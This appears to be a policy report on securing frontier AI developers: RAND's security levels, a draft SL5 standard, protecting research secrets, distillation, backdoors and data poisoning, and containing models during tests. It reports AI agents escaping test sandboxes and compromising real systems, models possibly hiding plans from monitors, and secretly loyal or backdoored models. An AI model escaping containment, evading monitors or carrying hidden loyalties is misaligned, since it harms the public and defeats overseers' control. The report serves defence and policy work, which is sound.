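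SL5 is for a developer whose model is a top-priority target for one of the world's most capable states. The company keeps every copy of the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside sealed hardware that can run the model but can't output its weights. Armed guards protect the site, and no employee works with the system alone. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and other signs of tampering. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. The company has eight independent layers of defence.

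At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the product running. If an employee loses the only key to some data, the data can't be recovered. If the system breaks down, engineers can't connect an outside device to diagnose it, even when customers are waiting. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that those trying would probably need help from national security agencies.

### One model from training to customer use

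Suppose a developer trains a model whose weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The table shows what happens to the weights at four stages under RAND's recommendations.

| Stage | Main controls at SL3 | Main controls at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dedicated machines; two people approve changes to sensitive code | A completely isolated network; nobody works alone |
| Research on the trained model | Software that resists copying, a cap on output or a sealed room | Work in person on the isolated network |
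| Copying the weights to the servers that customers use | Approval by several people, including a senior executive; a fixed number of copies | Staff load the weights into sealed hardware before it leaves the isolated network |
| Customer use | Customers exchange text with the model; monitors block attempts to copy it | The sealed hardware runs the model and limits what it can output |

SL3 and SL5 differ most in how the weights move to the customer servers. At SL3, the weights travel encrypted, so a thief who got both the file and its key would have the model. At SL5, they leave the isolated network only inside a tamper-resistant device. RAND based this idea on the devices that protect the internet's most sensitive encryption keys, but it didn't know of anyone who had built such a device for AI models.

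In one of RAND's SL3 examples for the research stage, an output cap lets each approved researcher take 1 GB a month out of the protected system. One dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove all 1 TB of weights. But RAND suggested allowing perhaps 50 accounts with such a quota, and an attacker who controlled all of them would need only 20 months.

The attacker could also compress the weights before removing them. RAND warned that a model can still work well with only four bits per weight. If the developer uses 16 bits, the attacker would have to remove only 250 GB, which would take 50 accounts five months. Together, the 50 quotas allow 600 GB a year, or 60% of the full weights, but RAND suggested elsewhere that total output should stay below 1% a year. To meet that limit, this developer would have to cut each quota from 1 GB to about 17 MB a month. At that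 rate, stealing even the compressed weights would take 25 years.

For SL5, RAND suggested that no more than 50 GB a month should leave the isolated network, whatever the size of the model. At that rate, an attacker could take all of a one-terabyte model in 20 months, while a ten-terabyte model would take almost 17 years. The developer of the smaller model would therefore rely heavily on the people who must review and approve everything that leaves.

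### The 2026 standard for SL5

RAND said its lists of controls were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In March 2026, a nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for the top level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adapts 43 controls in ten families from NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. For most controls, it reproduces NIST's text and adds instructions for AI developers.

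The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, a frontier developer could begin operating at SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft doesn't call for anyone to operate at SL5 today. It deals mainly with buildings, hardware and staff vetting because these take years to arrange, though it also covers network isolation and the screening of incoming data. Many other controls that SL5 needs will have to come from existing high-security standards or later versions of the draft.

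The building rules draw on the US government's requirements for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks radio signals, and windows are allowed only if a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

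The standard sets five grades of sensitivity for staff, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. The company rescreens people in the lowest grade every 18 months and those in the highest every 13. Thiergart and colleagues admit that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and they leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5.

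Hardware may be the slowest part of the standard to meet. AI chips must be able to prove their identity, block unapproved code and hide the weights from the host computer. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks. A developer that wants more secure chips has to persuade the manufacturer before the manufacturer finishes the design.

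The draft also changes the network layout, putting the weights in small protected areas called Weight Enclaves inside a larger network with no outside connection. Only tested and approved code can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Researchers and AI models can run less restricted experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. This seems more practical than subjecting all research to the strictest rules, but it creates a problem for companies that train one model across several data centres. Each enclave has to stay in a single building, and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this might make such training impossible.

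Even the target date may be too late. The standard is mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research, since a state would have a strong motive to steal or sabotage a system that could do that research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national program to speed up work on hardware, software, staff and facilities. As the lead author of RAND's framework, Nevo knows the difficulties well but also has a stake in the idea.

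### What level companies have reached

Public estimates put the leading companies at around SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun parts of SL4, and that some others were much further behind. Thiergart based this personal judgment on working with the companies, and didn't name the companies at each level or publish any evidence.

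RAND's disputed assessments of December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Outsiders cannot check many of the controls at that level, including how many people can copy the weights and whether two people really approve each change. An outside assessment could therefore miss strong defences, or weaknesses that only an employee would know about.

The two estimates are similar, but different people made them with different information and neither gave a precise score, so they don't show that security stayed the same for a year and a half. They are still more useful than the companies' promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists measures to protect model weights as a common element of 12 companies' policies, but these policies describe what the companies intend to do and don't show whether they have done it.

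A single security level can also hide differences in how well a company protects each copy of its weights. A company might have SL4's special hardware but also have a forgotten copy of its weights on an SL2 server. Under RAND's framework, its weights would be only as safe as that server. Anyone who claims that a company has reached a given level should be able to say which copies of which models the claim covers.

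### Weak points of the framework

The levels are based mostly on expert judgment. Nobody has tested them by building systems at all five levels and having teams of the right size attack them. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and many gave their views in words or ranges instead of scores. The researchers combined these views into what they called a "center of mass" of opinion. This was a sensible way to use people with secret or specialised knowledge, but it makes the scores look more exact than they are.

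The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about some details of SL3, and much more deeply about how to stop states. Their views on states ranged from thinking that the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about caps on output, which some called extremely useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

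The experts overwhelmingly agreed, though, that confidential computing would be a major improvement. They also agreed that it is important to have well-built basic systems that let a security team see and control what is happening. A lawmaker could rely on RAND's framework more confidently for these measures than for the exact number of people who may enter a room.

Another problem is how RAND decided that an attack was too unlikely to worry about. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of working for a criminal gang. It would score 1, so the rule would leave the defence against it to a higher level. But if ten gangs tried it independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. RAND acknowledged that repeated attempts raise the total risk. Success here means only getting closer to the weights, which other defences might still protect, but a developer with many enemies should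 probably not treat a score of 1 as safe.

The attacker classes may also be going out of date. RAND defined them in 2024 by people, time and money, and AI can now do some of an attacker's work. OC3 describes a team of ten professionals, but the Hacktron team that used Claude to break into OpenAI had three researchers. One break-in doesn't prove that every small group can now match a criminal syndicate, and the researchers didn't steal any weights. But if AI lets three people do the work of ten, a company that prepares for RAND's definition of OC2 may face an OC3-level attack from a group it had considered harmless.

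Caps on output have a similar weakness, because they work only while the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. If developers fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models, a thief could steal one without exceeding the cap. Both RAND and the SL5 standard acknowledge this, and the standard calls for other controls if models shrink this way.

The hardest question is whether SL5 can work for a model that people use every day. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a company could let anyone run a model at SL5 at all. The draft standard doesn't solve this for ordinary customers, because it covers training and internal use on a network without outside connections, and a public chatbot needs an outside connection.

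RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 data centres that run trained models, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. In 2024, RAND had judged that SL5 was not possible. The design separates the system into tightly controlled parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proofs that key components behave correctly. It is still only a design, and RAND recommends detailed planning and prototypes as the next step.

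The design also has limits that a commercial developer would find hard to accept. The data centre has few outside connections, its software stays fixed and few people can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users may accept a slow or inconvenient system in return for protection.

Thiergart argued that the strict separation of information in American secret programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and few of its engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart therefore wants to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where they don't fit. Until that happens, SL5 looks more realistic for a few isolated models than for a company's whole business.

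## Protecting research secrets, model integrity and test environments

A company could protect its weights at SL5 and still lose the ideas behind them, because a researcher can share an idea without copying a file. Weight security also won't reveal tampering with the training data, and it won't necessarily stop a model under test from attacking someone else's computers. These problems need separate duties, and inspectors could check some of those duties much more easily than others.

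### Research secrets

A stolen training method could improve every model a thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights provide one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead of a rival's would need about an eighth of the computing power to get the same result.

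Their July 2026 report draws on the views of 20 experts and sorts 44 attack routes into the nine categories RAND used for model weights. Thirty-eight of the routes come from that earlier work. Most of the six new ones involve people. For example, an attacker might draw a secret out of an employee in conversation, get it from a former employee or read it over somebody's shoulder. Even amateurs can use several of the routes, because these depend more on the company's mistakes, such as an exposed password or a badly configured system, than on the attacker's skill.

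Secrets this small are hard to protect with technical controls. In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model, capping what each researcher could take out at 17 MB a month would delay a thief for decades. But 17 MB is enough for more than 5,000 pages of notes, and a researcher can explain an idea in conversation without sending any data. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an insight as important as the attention mechanism, a central part of the design of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

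RAND's main proposal for protecting research secrets is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what their work requires. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same classes of attacker as its levels for model weights, and each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
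| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with their own access lists; no personal devices for AI research; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
| ISL4 | Most state operations | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel and social media; a duty to report relationships; remote work only from approved places |
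| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings; government-style clearance; no remote work; further travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

The top two levels would take away much of employees' ordinary freedom. They would also hurt the research, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas and ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Some researchers would presumably quit rather than accept these restrictions, which would increase the risk from former employees, one of the 44 routes.

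The experts disagreed about whether the secrets were worth such strict protection, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the protection would be expensive. Those from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for measures such as soundproofing, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential.

RAND leaves that decision to each company. A legal duty couldn't do the same, because a company could avoid it by declaring that nothing it knows is sensitive. But requiring ISL4 for all research would be excessive. A law could more reasonably require developers to classify their research and protect the most sensitive parts at ISL3, which RAND compares to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. The law would also have to keep RAND's protection for whistleblowers, because rules against discussing research could easily stop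 employees from warning the public about a dangerous model.

An inspector could check many of the precautions against leaks, for example by logging in as an employee and trying to open another team's files, or by checking whether people who left last month still have working accounts. But the inspector couldn't establish that nobody had leaked secrets. A rule that required specific precautions would therefore work better than one that required a company to prevent leaks, which would be almost impossible to enforce.

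### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival learn from a model without access to its weights or the developer's secrets. The developer can try to block suspicious customers, but these customers are hard to recognise. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes campaigns that use hundreds of throwaway or resold accounts, false identities and sometimes millions of prompts. If 500 accounts sent a million prompts over a month, each would send about 67 a day, no more than a busy customer might.

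Both the public and the developer have an interest in stopping this, because safeguards don't reliably carry over into the copy, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. It also reports that Chris Meserole, who runs the industry's Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. His testimony is weak evidence of how much distillation matters, because he represents companies that lose business to the copies and because foreign developers also do their own research. Even Representative Pat Harrigan, who wants action against distillation, puts the lead at 6–12 months.

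In October 2026, Harrigan and Representative George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack. This could be difficult because developers also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and people who share open models often train them on other models' answers.

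Two earlier bills take other approaches. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify and punish foreign organisations that carry out these attacks, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The second bill, from July, would make it easier for companies to share information about attacks, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

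These bills concentrate on guidance, punishment and cooperation. A duty on developers might require them to verify large customers, look for groups of linked accounts and cut off any they find. An inspector could test this by opening a batch of accounts under false names and counting the answers they collected before the company noticed. The test would measure how well the company detected such accounts, but not how many real campaigns had succeeded.

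### Hidden changes to a model

A secretly altered model may pass its tests and go to customers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might write sound software for most customers but add security flaws when it detected that it was working for the US government. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a future model with a "secret loyalty", which would look for ways to help the attacker without needing a trigger.

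An attacker could alter the data a model learns from, the code that filters that data or the finished weights. Altering the data may not require a break-in, because developers train on huge amounts of public text. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of various sizes, up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

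Filters catch some poisoned text, but they would have to be extraordinarily good to stop an attack. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker could get enough past the filter by planting about 287 million tokens, less than 0.0003% of the training data. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on filters alone.

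A duty to keep records of origin would require the developer to document where its data came from, who changed it and, if a model generated it, which one. After an attack, these records would help investigators work out which models were trained on the bad data, though they wouldn't prevent the attack itself. Without them, a company might have to distrust every model it had trained since the attack.

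A developer can check that a model's weights are unchanged by using a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. The developer records the hash of the model it approved and regularly compares it with the hash of the model its customers are using. This is a good defence against someone swapping the weights, but it can't detect poisoned training data, because a model that was already compromised when the developer approved it will still match the recorded hash.

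It also doesn't work well during training, when the weights are supposed to change. The company could save a copy at every step, but a one-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps would fill 100,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, but such runs aren't yet practical for frontier models.

They also want more than one person to approve any change to training data or filters and any release of a new model. This protects against dishonest engineers and, perhaps more importantly, dishonest executives, who can often override security controls and may have the most to gain from a model that is secretly loyal to them. A rule that exempted the chief executive would not address this danger.

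Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST put these protections into a voluntary standard that also covers secrecy. It would have three levels, matching the attackers at SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would write the lowest level first and leave the highest until the technology was ready. Banerjee and Aarne specify which attackers each level should stop but haven't yet assigned controls to each level, so an inspector couldn't use the proposal to certify a company.

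An inspector could already check individual duties. Comparing two hashes takes little judgment, and approval records should show who agreed to each change. The inspector could also slip known bad samples into the data and see if the filters caught them. But these checks would not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Asking it questions is unlikely to set off an unknown trigger, and studying its internal workings is expensive and can also miss hidden behaviour.

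Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into a developer's systems and specialist firms try to poison copies of its models. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, the exercises could become mandatory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure.

### Keeping models inside their test environments

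Since nobody can be certain that a model is trustworthy, a developer should test it in an environment that would contain it even if it misbehaved. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, which often run with safeguards off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test. But a developer that left all such safeguards on might underestimate the danger, so the test environment has to contain the model instead.

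OpenAI's August 2026 plan is a reasonable guide to what a containment duty could include. The table lists its measures alongside ways an inspector might check them.

| Duty | What OpenAI adopted or announced | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate virtual machines for high-risk work, with two independent layers of network controls | Switch off one layer and see if the other holds |
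| Internet access | A short list of approved destinations; no direct access for high-risk tests | Try to reach other sites from inside |
| Credentials | No shared credential for new research workloads | Search the environment for keys that open other systems |
| Monitoring | Automatic review of models' reasoning and actions; staff on call at all hours | Stage a harmless alert |
| Power to stop a test | A pause if staff can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes; clearer rules on who decides | Time the shutdown |

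The two layers of network controls have to be independent. If each independently had a 1% chance of failing, both would fail only once in 10,000 times. But if they shared software and an agent found a flaw in it, two layers would be little better than one. OpenAI also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that its test environments can reach. A law should cover these services too, because a well-built sandbox is of little use if it connects to a less secure service.

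The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of June 27, when staff understood what the agents were doing and let the test continue. Staff couldn't have dismissed that alert as false, so the new rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so a severe case might run for about an hour before a pause. In July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. But the monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning and would be less useful if models learned to hide their plans.

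OpenAI lets the staff who receive a severe alert end the experiment, but it can change this policy at any time. In August, it still planned to clarify who decides, more generally, whether to stop or restart tests. A law could require every developer to name a person on each shift who can stop any test without asking the research team, and to have someone else approve the restart. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that a House proposal from July would require developers to be able to shut their systems down quickly. That would help, but OpenAI's problem on June 27 seems to have been the decision to continue rather than the lack of a switch.

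Anthropic has automated part of that decision with a classifier, a program that labels a model's actions as safe or suspicious. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is much faster than waiting for staff to respond, but a false alarm would also end a legitimate test.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It announced this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. A ban on live access is easier to check than a list of approved sites, because any connection is a violation. But under a ban, developers can't fully test how a model behaves on the live internet, where many customers will use it.

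A ban also has to cover outside testers. The open connection behind Anthropic's July incidents came from a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The developer and the tester may each have assumed the other had closed the connection. A containment duty should make the developer responsible for checking that the connection is closed before the test begins, whoever runs the computers.

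Inspectors could check containment more directly than secrecy or integrity, because they can test the barriers and time the response. But passing an inspection would be limited evidence of safety, since OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Inspectors would need to return often, especially after a developer built a more capable model. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test its defences regularly.

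Containment can also be expensive and delay training. OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen its systems, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) was still on hold on August 26. The company described the cost and delays as significant but gave no figure. A developer that built strong isolation before an incident might avoid some of that disruption, but its research would still be slower and it would run fewer realistic tests.

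## How to write a security rule in advance

Lawmakers who want developers to take precautions like these before a disaster need a duty that companies can follow and inspectors can check. They have to choose the form of the rule, the threshold at which it applies and the date it starts. A bad choice on one can make the others ineffective, since a strict rule does little good if it exempts the company with the most dangerous model or takes effect after somebody has stolen that model.

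### Four ways to write the same duty

Mitch and colleagues compared prescriptive rules with two flexible kinds, outcome-based and risk-informed. The table gives the main trade-offs they found.

| Form | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Consistent protection across companies; clear wording; easier to follow and enforce | Ignores differences between companies; encourages box-ticking |
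| Flexible (outcome-based or risk-informed) | Suits different kinds of company; leaves room for new methods; makes companies think about security | Lets companies spend too little; takes more work to check; hard on small firms |

Some drawbacks of flexible rules matter less for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of security plans to study. Developers keep rebuilding their systems, so the rigidity of prescriptive rules is a bigger problem. The payment card industry has a prescriptive standard but lets a company use a different control if it can show that the control meets the same objective. This works only if the regulator has enough staff to judge the requests, and the regulator had too few under the pipeline directives.

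The next table illustrates the differences with four ways of limiting who can copy a model's weights, using the cap of 20 people that RAND suggested for SL3.

| Form | Possible wording | What a careless company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | No more than 20 employees may have permission to copy the weights, and two of them must approve each copy. | Give the same permission to an AI agent, which isn't an employee |
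| Outcome-based | The developer must prevent a criminal syndicate from copying the weights. | Let hundreds of people copy them and claim success because nobody has noticed a theft |
| Risk-informed | The developer must assess the risk of theft and limit access accordingly. | Decide that the risk is low and change nothing |
| Mixed | The cap of 20 covers people and software. The developer must assess a fixed list of threats, and each year an outside team with a syndicate's resources must try to copy the weights. | Tighten security for the test and relax it afterwards |

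A prescriptive rule fails in situations its drafter didn't anticipate, and a rule about AI requires anticipating a lot. For example, someone drafting a rule in 2023 might not have considered that software could request access.

Under the outcome-based version, the lack of a known theft doesn't show that a company complied, because a theft can go unnoticed for years. The rule needs a test that a company can fail. It also needs to specify an attacker that companies can realistically stop. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a standard requiring developers to keep sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. Anthropic itself says no frontier developer can fully do this yet. If such a standard took effect tomorrow, every developer would probably be in violation, and the regulator would have to punish all of them or ignore the rule.

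Under the risk-informed version, even an honest company could protect its weights too little if it counted only its own losses, because it would leave out most of the harm that a stolen model could do. The rule would have to require the assessment to cover harm to the public, and the regulator would need the power to reject an assessment that is too optimistic.

The mixed version closes most of these gaps, and it resembles the government-enforced system that Mitch and colleagues sketched. Their system has a prescriptive baseline at about SL3, outcome-based standards for stronger attackers, and stricter demands on developers of riskier models. Unannounced tests would make it harder for a company to tighten security only for the day of an annual test. A mixed rule is longer, though, and leaves more room for legal disputes. A company that failed the test might argue that it had installed every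 control on the list, so the law should state that this is no defence.

A law can also let each company write its own standard and then hold the company to it. California's SB 53 does this, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a company could in effect promise to do almost nothing. A company could also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new policy. Such a law still makes it harder for companies to lie about their security, but it doesn't require any particular level of security.

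### Established practice or new standards

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks lawmakers already have most of what they need. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that longstanding good practice could have prevented the summer's breaches, and that developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they had monitored their tests poorly. In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, had urged lawmakers to focus on risks that the incidents had demonstrated, and to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. Some members of Congress might support even less new law. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a December 2 hearing indicated that current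 law may already provide suitable ways to enforce security.

EFF's approach has practical advantages. Engineers know how to isolate and monitor a test environment, and inspectors know how to check their work. A rule requiring these measures could take effect soon, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to justify it.

A rule based only on demonstrated risks would miss those absent from the public record. If a state stole model weights and kept the theft hidden, that risk could remain undemonstrated. Ordinary security practice also isn't designed to stop the state operations that RAND's higher security levels are meant for.

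The two approaches overlap more than they seem to, since even the draft standard for SL5 starts from an existing government catalogue of controls. Lawmakers could make the established measures binding at once and commission new standards for defending against state attackers. Delaying the basic measures until the new standards were ready would be a mistake, because a developer that can't keep its own agents off the internet is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

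In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for a law that would let the government, rather than the companies, set binding security standards. The companies know their systems best, so the government would probably write bad rules if it didn't consult them. But the final decision should belong to someone who doesn't have to pay to comply with the rules.

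### Which companies the rule covers

Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, which is hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues therefore describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what matters and what is measurable. American law already uses simple thresholds of this kind. For example, it exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some federal record-keeping duties.

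The main candidates for frontier AI are training compute, revenue and measured capability. They miss different companies.

| Threshold | When the developer knows that it applies | Does it catch a powerful model that is never released? | Does it catch a small firm with a powerful model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Yes, if the rule applies from the start of training | Not if the firm builds cheaply on an existing model |
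| Revenue | Once it has the year's accounts | Only if the company earns enough from other products | No |
| Measured capability | After at least some of the training | Only if the rule requires tests of internal models | Yes, if somebody tests the model |

Compute is a useful basis for a security rule because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, by which time somebody could have stolen it. A common threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. Mitch and colleagues used it for their top tier, in which developers would have to defend against states. Developers between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would need only the baseline controls and a yearly audit.

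A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If that continued for two years, a threshold set at today's frontier would also cover models with a sixteenth of the new frontier's compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms that might not be able to comply. Better algorithms, on the other hand, would let capable models fall below the threshold. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, in two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with an eighth of the compute. The developer would then be in the middle tier and would no longer have to defend an equally capable model against states.

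In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest that whether lawmakers should raise the threshold as the frontier advances depends partly on how well society adapts. If a model is dangerous mainly because its hacking skills exceed current defences, it becomes less dangerous as those defences improve, and the threshold can rise. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen for which there is still no vaccine remains as dangerous as before, even after other companies have built more capable models.

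Developers can also make a model more capable without a huge training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing power when it answers. Because of the last technique, danger can depend on how somebody runs the weights as well as on how the developer trained them. A rule can also fail because of what it counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning afterwards. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss this model if it counted only pre-training, even though the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

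A revenue threshold is easier for outsiders to verify because companies keep accounts, and it spares firms that can't afford a security team. But it would also exempt a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product or revenue, however powerful its model. A spending threshold like the one in Anthropic's proposal would cover that start-up, but not a firm that had cheaply copied or improved someone else's model.

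Measured capability tracks the danger most closely, but it depends on the quality of the tests. A company that doesn't look hard for a dangerous ability may not find it, and even careful tests can be inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers either announced early warning alerts or said they couldn't rule out that further tests would show a new model had crossed a capability threshold. A rule that applies only when a developer confirms a dangerous ability wouldn't require protection for these models. A rule that applies whenever the developer can't rule out such an ability would be safer, but it would also cover some harmless models.

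Whatever the measure, the rule shouldn't wait for release, since the Hugging Face attack came from an internal prototype during OpenAI's own tests.

A security law could combine these measures. It could cover any company that exceeds either a compute or a spending threshold, then use capability tests to decide how much protection each model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds have separate functions, and that compute serves as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A regulator could also have the power to add a smaller firm whose model did well on the capability tests, but it would have to know that the firm existed, which is hard if the firm has never released anything.

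It makes particular sense for a security duty to apply to the whole company because the same staff, buildings and networks often protect several models. A company can't easily vet its engineers for one model and leave them unvetted for the next. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favors company-wide rules for AI regulation in general because models change so quickly. But the strictest security controls should apply only to the assets that need them, or the company would have to guard a harmless translation model as closely as a dangerous one.

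### When the duty has to start

Several developers have adopted if-then commitments, under which a company will strengthen its security if, for example, tests show that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) credits these policies with clear internal triggers for stricter measures. The approach seems fair because developers don't have to pay for protection until they have something dangerous to protect.

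A rule that takes effect only when a test reveals a dangerous ability works well for precautions that a company can take in a day, such as blocking certain questions, but badly for security that takes years to build. By then the weights already exist, and a thief can copy them while the company is only starting to build the security.

To avoid this, the duty has to start early enough for the company to finish the work and for somebody to check it. If *t* is the expected date of the dangerous capability, *b* the building time and *c* the checking time, the latest safe start date *s* is given by

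*s* = *t* − *b* − *c*

Suppose strong protection takes three years to build and six months to check, and developers expect the capability in one year. Then *s* is 1 − 3 − 0.5, or −2.5, so the duty should have started two and a half years ago. The table shows what happens with later start dates, counting from today and assuming that companies start work only when the duty does.

| When the duty starts | When the protection is ready and checked | How long the model lacks full protection |
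|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years ago | In 1 year | No time |
| Today | In 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| When the capability arrives, in 1 year | In 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| When tests confirm it, 6 months later | In 5 years | 4 years |

Starting today gains a year over waiting for the capability, though it doesn't solve the problem. Lawmakers who have missed the start date can still change the other quantities. They can shorten *b* by paying for faster work on secure hardware, shorten *c* by having inspectors check each part during construction, or move *t* by making the developer postpone the training run until its security is ready. Belfield suggests that companies might eventually need a regulator's approval before a frontier training run, based partly on their information security. That would be a much heavier burden than a security rule, which gives lawmakers who dislike the idea more reason to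 start early.

In the meantime, a law could require measures that take weeks or months, such as deleting spare copies of the weights and cutting the number of people who can reach them. These wouldn't stop a top-priority state operation, but they would remove some of the easier ways to steal the weights.

A law could also separate the slow work from the rest, as the SL5 draft does with its target of six months from decision to operation. If checking took another six months, the final duty would have to start only one year before the capability arrived. The law could therefore require companies to prepare buildings and order hardware now, and leave the most disruptive restrictions on staff until later. The preparation would come too late for a capability one year away, but it could be ready for one five years away.

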